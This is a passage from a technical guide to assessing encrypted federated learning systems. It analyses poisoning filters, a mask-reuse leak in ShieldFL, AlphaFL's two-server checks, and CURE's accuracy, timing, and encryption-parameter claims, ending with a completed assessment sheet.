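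An extreme update could also break the filter. In the published illustration, the polynomial follows the smooth step for scores between −15 and 15. Outside such a range, a polynomial of degree 32 grows very rapidly, so a client with an extremely negative score might get a huge weight instead of one near zero, which would ruin the average for everyone. Clients could prevent this by proving in zero knowledge that their updates stay within limits. The experiments don't test this attack, or one in which the attacker knows the filter and trains its update to pass.

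The encrypted division has a problem that needs no attacker. CKKS can't divide, so the server approximates 1/S by starting from x = 4 − 4S and twice replacing x with x(2 − S · x). Working through the algebra gives

x = (1 − (1 − 2S)⁸) / S

This is exact when S is one half, roughly the value a good filter produces when half the clients are attackers. If all clients are honest and S is 0.9, the result is 17% too small, and the server would shrink the model by that much in every round. At S = 1, the model would be multiplied by zero. Starting from x = 1 would reduce the error at 0.9 to 0.01% but create a 6% error at one half. The clients could also decrypt S and do the division themselves, but this would reveal roughly how many updates the filter rejected.

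### ShieldFL: two servers and a reused mask

Another approach divides the key between two servers that must not collude. ShieldFL (2022) does this with a variant of Paillier encryption. Each client scales its gradient to length 1, encrypts it and sends it to server A. With server B's help, server A compares every gradient with the previous round's aggregate and treats the least similar one as probably poisoned. The more closely another gradient resembles that one, the less weight it gets. ShieldFL singles out a gradient this way in every round, even if all the clients are honest.

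The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for two vectors x and y of length 1 is the sum of the products x_k · y_k. Paillier's scheme can't multiply two encrypted numbers, so server A adds a random mask to both vectors and partly decrypts them. Server B finishes the decryption and computes on the masked numbers.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that this can reveal every gradient to server B. For each comparison, server A adds the same mask to the gradient and to the aggregate, so subtracting one masked vector from the other removes it:

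| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Previous aggregate | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Mask | (5, −3) | (−2, 7) |
| Masked gradient, which B sees | (5.8, −2.4) | (−2, 8) |
| Masked aggregate, which B sees | (5.6, −2.2) | (−1.4, 7.8) |
| Difference, which B can compute | (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.6, 0.2) |

Server B now knows how each gradient differs from the aggregate, so if it learns any one of these vectors, it can calculate the rest. Clients receive the aggregate as part of training, so server B only has to register as a client. It then adds the aggregate, (0.6, 0.8), to the differences and obtains the gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Wu, Luo and colleagues argue that registering is compatible with ShieldFL's assumption of honest-but-curious servers, since server B still follows every step of the protocol.

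The leak was probably missed in the original security argument because each masked vector looks random on its own, and the leak appears only when server B combines two of them. In a simulation proof, the simulator has to reproduce everything server B sees at once, including the differences between the masked vectors, and no simulator could do that without some information about the gradients. Researchers have also found leaks in PEFL and LSFL, which, like ShieldFL, use a pair of servers to compare gradients.

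Wu, Luo and colleagues say that using separate masks would close the leak but make the similarity wrong. This seems too pessimistic, because Server A knows both masks and could remove their effect from the products under encryption, as VAFL does when it multiplies encrypted matrices.

Their own repair replaces Paillier's scheme with CKKS, so that server A can multiply the two encrypted vectors itself. Server A adds a fresh mask to the products, and server B decrypts the masked products, adds them up and returns the total. For client 1, both products are 0.48. With masks of 7 and −2, server B gets 7.48 and −1.52 and returns 5.96. Server A subtracts the sum of the masks, 5, to get the similarity, 0.96. Server B never sees two vectors with the same mask, and the servers need two rounds of messages instead of four.

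### What the repair leaves open

The repair fixes the comparison but keeps ShieldFL's way of distributing keys, which has a more serious weakness. Clients need to decrypt the aggregate, so a trusted key centre splits the secret key afresh for each client into two parts that add up to the full key. It gives one part to the client and the other to server A. If server A registers as a client, as server B did in the attack on ShieldFL, it receives both parts and can decrypt every gradient it has stored. It can do the same by colluding with any client.

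This follows from the published setup. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Wu, Luo and colleagues, which covers two honest-but-curious servers but not a server that also controls a client. The servers could avoid the problem by converting the aggregate to each client's own key, as HE-OFT does with its labels.

Wu, Luo and colleagues also state that honest clients' gradients stay private if one server is malicious, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. A malicious server A could read a gradient one entry at a time. To get the first entry, it multiplies the encrypted gradient by (1, 0, 0, …) instead of by the aggregate, adds a mask as usual, and requests the total from server B. Server B receives only masked numbers, so it can't detect the substitution.

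### AlphaFL: malicious clients and a malicious server

Filtering client updates gives no assurance about what the server computes afterwards. In the protocol by Bendoukha and colleagues, a dishonest server could skip the filter or give a hospital a weight of zero. The hospital couldn't easily notice, because nobody decrypts the weights. A proof of correct evaluation would solve this problem, but it would have to cover the whole filter as well as the average.

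*AlphaFL*, by Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues (2025), protects against harmful updates and dishonest computation in one protocol. It uses secret sharing between two servers instead of HE. One server must be honest, but the attacker may control the other server and some of the clients, and can make them depart from the protocol.

Each client splits every number x in its update into two shares, one for each server. With x comes an authentication tag, α · x, which the servers also hold in shares. Neither server knows the secret number α, only a share of it, so neither can alter x and adjust the tag to match. The servers then carry out these steps on the shares:

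1. They check that no entry of an update exceeds a fixed limit.
2. They check the length of each update against a bound that they compute from all the clients' updates.
3. They replace each update that fails the length check with zeros.
4. They add up the updates and verify the tags before accepting the total.

Neither server learns the bound or which updates passed. Elsa, an earlier system with two servers, reveals the results of the check, so an attacker could work out the bound by submitting updates of different lengths. If the tags don't match, the honest server stops the protocol. This protects the model from tampering, but it also lets a malicious server halt training at any time.

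*AlphaFL* takes 25% to 79% longer than Elsa but needs less communication. These figures are for a version that assumes no client colludes with a server. In that version, clients compute their own tags using α, which is the same for all of them. A single client could therefore give α to a malicious server, which could then forge tags for every client's updates. The version that withstands collusion keeps α from the clients and needs more work to compute the tags. An assessor should check that a paper's running times and threat model refer to the same version.

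The choice of bound also matters. Jiang and colleagues set it to the mean length of all updates, although the median had been suggested for earlier systems. If eight honest clients send updates of length 1, one attacker sends length 100 and an accomplice sends length 10, the mean is 11.8. The servers reject the attacker's update but accept the accomplice's, which is ten times as long as an honest one, if it also passes the limit on single entries. With the median, the bound would be 1. Even without attackers, using the mean would make the servers reject every honest client whose update is longer than average. Jiang and colleagues leave the best choice of bound to other research.

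A limit on the length of client updates doesn't stop an attacker whose updates stay below it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors triggered by rare inputs can survive such checks for a long time, and that a patient attacker can maintain them with occasional weak updates.

Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, therefore monitor the decrypted model in use instead of filtering the encrypted updates. They look for neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs but respond strongly to a trigger, and reject the prediction for any input that activates them unusually. Setting the thresholds requires a small clean dataset. In their experiments, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time, and the method detected all poisoned images. The defence is useful only if it rarely rejects ordinary inputs, but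 a rare, genuine input might activate the same neurons as a trigger.

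## Judging the experiments behind a security claim

Experiments on encrypted training can show that the protected system still learns, how long training takes, and whether a particular attack works. Showing that every attack fails requires a proof.

A single successful run can be enough to show that an attack works. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, Narasimhan (2026) gives an example in which a hospital encrypts four measurements from a patient, a lab applies its secret linear model to the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the risk score. If the hospital submits four zeros, the score is the model's constant term. If it submits a 1 for one measurement and zeros for the rest, the score is the constant plus that measurement's weight. Five queries therefore reveal the whole model. Narasimhan ran them through real CKKS encryption and recovered every coefficient to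 within 1.2 · 10⁻¹³.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 1% after 300 trials and roughly 14% after 20. It applies only to the same attack under the same conditions.

### Accuracy from simulated noise

CURE, in which the server trains the first layers with encrypted weights, shows how much an assessor can learn from the reported experiments. Kanpak and colleagues didn't train their networks to the end under encryption. They estimated the final accuracy by simulation:

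1. They ran the encrypted network and a plaintext copy side by side for three epochs, and measured how far the decrypted values differed from the plaintext ones.
2. They trained in ordinary plaintext software, using the same polynomial in place of the activation function and the same rounding. At each layer they added random noise to match the measured errors and the noise growth that the encryption library reported.
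3. They recorded the test accuracy once training had converged.

The table gives the results when the server computes the first two layers. The first three networks classify handwritten digits and the last classifies heart recordings.

| Network | Accuracy in plaintext | Accuracy with simulated noise | Largest error in the encrypted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple MLP | 94.74% | 93.86% | 5.8 · 10⁻⁷ |
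| MLP | 97.25% | 97.19% | 5.8 · 10⁻⁷ |
| LeNet | 98.95% | 98.76% | 1.3 · 10⁻⁷ |
| PTB-XL CNN | 62.83% | 62.78% | 5.0 · 10⁻⁸ |

This method is reasonable, and using real encrypted runs makes it much more credible than assuming the size of the noise would. The last three differences are small enough to be chance. LeNet's accuracy loss of 0.19 percentage points equals 19 images in the usual 10,000-image MNIST test set. In a 2024 version of the paper, Kanpak and colleagues reported 95.97% accuracy with encryption and 95.83% without it for a network of the same shape as the MLP. Encryption is unlikely to have improved the model, so random variation between runs can probably produce differences of this size.

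The Simple MLP's loss of 0.88 points is harder to explain by chance. Errors below one millionth seem too small to cause it, so the polynomial is the more likely cause. A plaintext run with the polynomial but no noise would separate the two effects.

Three epochs may also be too short to reveal errors that build up. Saengtong and colleagues found such errors in pFedCKKS, their encrypted federated averaging system. With an 18-bit scaling factor, accuracy collapsed within the standard 20 rounds. With 22 bits, training looked normal at first, but accuracy began to fall after 10 rounds on tweets and after 25 on handwritten characters, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. With 26 bits or more, accuracy held up for all 60 rounds.

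The 2024 version of CURE used a 30-bit scaling factor, which makes the same failure less likely. But CURE's server keeps its weights encrypted throughout training, whereas pFedCKKS clients decrypt and re-encrypt theirs every round, so a result from one doesn't directly apply to the other. A complete encrypted run would be better evidence, and it looks feasible. An epoch on the heart recordings reportedly takes 0.73 hours with one encrypted layer, so 30 epochs would take less than a day.

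The appendix describes adding the noise while fine-tuning a network "for additional epochs". If the earlier epochs had no noise, the simulation would miss any effect of the noise on early training.

There is no accuracy figure for ResNet, a larger image network. Kanpak and colleagues simulated a single block and found that the standard deviation of the noise grew by a factor of 1.414. If every block did the same, ten blocks would multiply the standard deviation by 32. It is unknown whether a ResNet could still learn with that much noise.

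### Time per sample and the "210x" claim

Kanpak and colleagues timed real encrypted computation, including the backward pass and the update. The table shows seconds per sample on 40 processor cores with a ring size of 2¹³, with one row for each split between server and client.

| Last layer the server computes | Simple MLP | MLP | LeNet | PTB-XL CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.439 | 1.476 | 0.198 | 0.109 |
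| Layer 3 | 0.529 | 1.781 | 0.745 | 0.221 |
| Layer 5 | 0.578 | 1.929 | 2.067 | 0.394 |
| Layer 7 | – | – | 2.987 | – |
| Layer 9 | – | – | 3.214 | – |

The accompanying text gives 6.5 seconds instead of 2.067 for LeNet with the split after layer 5, and 35,496 seconds, almost ten hours, at a ring size of 2¹⁶. At that rate, one epoch over 60,000 images would take about 67 years. A reported running time is therefore of little use without the encryption parameters.

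The abstract describes CURE as "up to 210x more efficient" than earlier systems. This compares it with a system by Nandakumar and colleagues that trains the MLP entirely under encryption. The comparison gives CURE ten more cores and encrypts only its first layer. Matching these conditions reduces the advantage:

| Comparison | Earlier system, per epoch | CURE, per epoch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
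| Headline claim | 667 hours, 30 cores | 3.17 hours, 40 cores, one layer encrypted | 210 |
| Same number of cores | 667 hours, 30 cores | 4.56 hours, 30 cores, one layer encrypted | 146 |
| Same cores, all layers encrypted | 667 hours, 30 cores | 5.46 hours, 30 cores | 122 |
| Glyph, a newer system, all layers encrypted | 38.4 hours, 24 cores | 6.83 hours, 24 cores | 5.6 |

Kanpak and colleagues report the factors of 146 and 122 themselves. They also checked whether CKKS was simply faster than BGV, the older system's scheme, and found that it sped up individual operations by at most 11%. They don't list each system's security level, and a fair comparison also requires those levels to match.

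For the digit images, the reported time per epoch doesn't match the time per sample. At 1.476 seconds each, 60,000 images take 24.6 hours, not 3.17, which would cut the factor of 210 to 27. With every layer encrypted, an epoch would take about 32 hours on 40 cores. On 24 cores it would take roughly 54 hours, longer than Glyph takes. The times for the heart recordings roughly agree, since 21,837 samples at 0.109 seconds each take 0.66 hours and the reported time is 0.73. Processing several images together might explain the short epoch time for the digits, but Kanpak and colleagues don't mention doing so. An assessor should ask for the log of a complete epoch.

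Another question is whether outsourcing saves the client any work. Kanpak and colleagues compared the client's running time under CURE with the time for plaintext training on the client's laptop. For LeNet, local training took 23.0 seconds, while CURE took 37.1 seconds with the split after layer 2 and 15.4 seconds with the split after layer 3. The accuracy figures are for the split after layer 2, where the client would have finished sooner by training alone. Outsourcing would still save the client storage space.

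### Checking the encryption parameters

A proof based on ring learning with errors guarantees little if the parameters make that problem easy. A larger ring makes the key harder to find, while a larger modulus makes it easier because the encryption error becomes smaller in comparison. The 2018 Homomorphic Encryption Security Standard therefore lists the largest safe modulus for each ring size. To use it, an assessor should:

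1. Find the ring size and the total modulus in bits. The total must include the extra primes used only for the evaluation keys, because an attacker can see those keys too.
2. Compare the total with the limit for the claimed security level.
3. Check that the secret key has the distribution that the limit assumes.
4. Check that the modulus provides enough levels for the whole computation.

At a ring size of 8,192 (2¹³), the coefficient modulus can be at most 218 bits for 128-bit security. The settings Saengtong and colleagues recommend use primes of 28, 26 and 28 bits, which total 82 bits, well below that limit.

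CURE's main experiments use the same ring size. The published paper says its parameters follow the standard, but neither the main text nor the appendices give the modulus. The 2024 version gives a 218-bit modulus, which is exactly at the limit, so adding a 30-bit prime to allow one more multiplication would exceed it. The published experiments use a newer version of the encryption library and a different activation function, so their modulus may differ.

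Neither version states the distribution of the secret key. The 218-bit limit applies to keys whose coefficients are −1, 0 and 1 in roughly equal numbers. Some systems use keys with far fewer nonzero coefficients to make bootstrapping easier, but such keys are easier to attack and need a separate security estimate.

It is also doubtful that the parameters provide enough levels for the fully encrypted MLP. A 218-bit modulus has room for at most seven 30-bit primes. The evaluation keys need one and the final decryption needs another, which leaves at most five levels. The MLP's three linear layers use at least one level each and its two activation functions use two each, so the forward pass alone needs at least seven.

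The server would have to bootstrap, but ordinary bootstrapping needs a much larger modulus than 218 bits. The fully encrypted runs may have used other parameters, refreshed the ciphertexts some other way, or left bootstrapping out of the timing. An assessor can find out from the public code. This matters less for a single encrypted linear layer, for which five levels are probably enough.

### Checking the library's settings

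A library may offer smudging noise, which protects the key when others see decrypted CKKS results, but leave it switched off. Narasimhan's experiments use the default CKKS mode of OpenFHE, an open-source library that calls smudging "noise flooding". Narasimhan explicitly claims no IND-CPA-D security for them and lists the steps left out:

- run the intended computation once to estimate its noise;
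- turn on noise flooding for decryption;
- generate a fresh key pair for the actual computation.

The estimate protects only the computation it was made for. According to Narasimhan, OpenFHE 1.5.1 doesn't include a published method for checking that the server later performs the same computation.

These omissions matter for one of Narasimhan's examples, a regression on lymphoma patients' data using threshold CKKS, because the aggregator holds the encrypted totals and also sees them decrypted. Narasimhan recommends following OpenFHE's guidance on noise flooding in real deployments of this kind. Few papers disclose as openly what their software settings leave unprotected.

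Readers can also use the reported precision to check whether an experiment used full smudging noise. Under the common recommendation for 128-bit security, this noise is 2⁶⁴ times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext. Narasimhan's scaling factor is 2⁵⁹, so full smudging would typically shift a decrypted total by at least 2⁵, or 32. The fitted coefficients differed from the plaintext ones by less than 2 · 10⁻¹², which would be impossible with that much noise.

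The same reasoning applies to CURE. At a scaling factor of 2³⁰, full smudging would increase errors from below one millionth to billions. CURE doesn't need smudging as long as no decrypted value leaves the client. If one does, an assessor should check how CURE's Lattigo-based code decrypts and rounds it.

An experiment may also not separate the parties. Narasimhan ran every party in one program, where code acting for one party could reach another's share of the key. Saengtong and colleagues simulated the clients and the server on one computer. Such tests can check the arithmetic, but not how a deployment stores keys or authenticates messages.

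### What an attack experiment should report

**The attacker's knowledge.** An experiment's write-up should list every key, message, weight, label and example the attacker has, so that an assessor can compare the list with the message table. The experiment exaggerates the danger if it gives the attacker a value that the real protocol encrypts, and understates it if it withholds a message that the protocol sends in plaintext.

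A backdoor is easy to plant if the attack is allowed to ruin the model's accuracy on its main task. A paper that tests a backdoor should therefore report that accuracy with and without the attack, over several runs, and separately for each class or group that the attack might target.

An attack's success should be measured against a baseline. Suppose a backdoored model assigns 30% of triggered images to the target class. If an honest model assigns 12% of the same images to that class, the attack adds only 18 percentage points. Triggered images that belong to the target class should not count as successes. Tests of label theft need a similar baseline, such as always guessing the most common label. For image reconstruction, the baseline could be the best guess an attacker can make without seeing any messages.

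**Adaptive attackers.** An attacker who knows about a defence will try to get around it. Experiments should test a filter for poisoned updates against an attacker who trains updates to pass the filter, and selective encryption against an attack designed for the entries left in plaintext. If a paper tests only attacks older than its defence, it may overstate how well the defence works.

**Real or simulated ciphertexts.** A plaintext simulation is enough to test tampering attacks, but testing attacks on the key requires real ciphertexts. An equation ties the error in a real ciphertext to the key, whereas simulated noise is a random number with no connection to the key. Kanpak and colleagues' simulation is therefore suitable for estimating accuracy but can't test whether a decrypted result exposes the key.

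Kanpak and colleagues report no attack experiments. This is a minor omission for a semi-honest server, because their theorem covers all efficient attacks by such a server, including undiscovered ones. Experiments would be more useful for a server that deviates from the protocol, which the theorem does not cover. An assessor could reverse the server's updates for a chosen group of samples, or replace its layers with fixed ones, and test whether the client notices.

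### A completed assessment sheet for CURE

"Open" marks an entry that needs the code or an answer from the developers.

| Question | Assessment of CURE | Check behind the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt? | The client alone | List who holds each key |
| What does the server see in plaintext? | The samples, unless the client encrypts them. Open: whether any trained biases or convolution weights stay in plaintext | Fill in the message table and compare it with the code |
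| What does the proof cover? | Confidentiality against a semi-honest server during training. The proof sketch needs small repairs | Compare the ideal functionality with the algorithm line by line |
| Do gradients leak? | No plaintext gradient reaches the server | Follow every message in the backward pass |
| What do decrypted results reveal? | The client sees the output for every batch, which is harmless if it owns the data. The server sees none unless the client releases them | Trace each decrypted value, including after training |
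| Can the server change the model? | Yes, by reversing updates or replacing its layers. No published test | Apply each possible ciphertext change to each message |
| Can the server find the key? | Not by following the protocol, if the parameters are sound and no decrypted values reach it. A malicious server might, if the client reacts visibly to bad results | List every decrypted value and every client reaction the server can see |
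| Is there protection against a dishonest server? | None. Kanpak and colleagues leave proofs of correct computation to future work | Match each attack to a protection |
| Could another client poison the model? | Not applicable, because the design has one client and assumes it is honest | Check the number of clients and the threat model |
| Does the model still learn? | Probably. LeNet reaches 98.76% instead of 98.95% in simulation | Compare simulated noise with encrypted runs. These lasted three epochs |
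| How fast is it? | From 0.109 to 3.214 seconds per sample on 40 cores. Open: the time per epoch on handwritten digits | Multiply the time per sample by the number of samples |
| Is it 210 times faster? | 122 times by the reported figures, with equal cores and all layers encrypted | Match hardware, encrypted layers and security level |
| Are the parameters safe? | The 2024 modulus is exactly at the 128-bit limit. Open: the published modulus and the key distribution | Compare ring size, modulus and key with the security standard |
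| Do the parameters support the computation? | Probably for one encrypted linear layer. Open: how deeper splits refresh their ciphertexts | Count the levels needed for a full training step |
| Does decryption add smudging noise? | Not at full strength, judging by the reported precision. This matters if decrypted values leave the client | Check the library's settings and the size of the errors |
| Have the developers tested attacks? | They report no attack experiments | Look for attacker knowledge, baselines and adaptive attacks |
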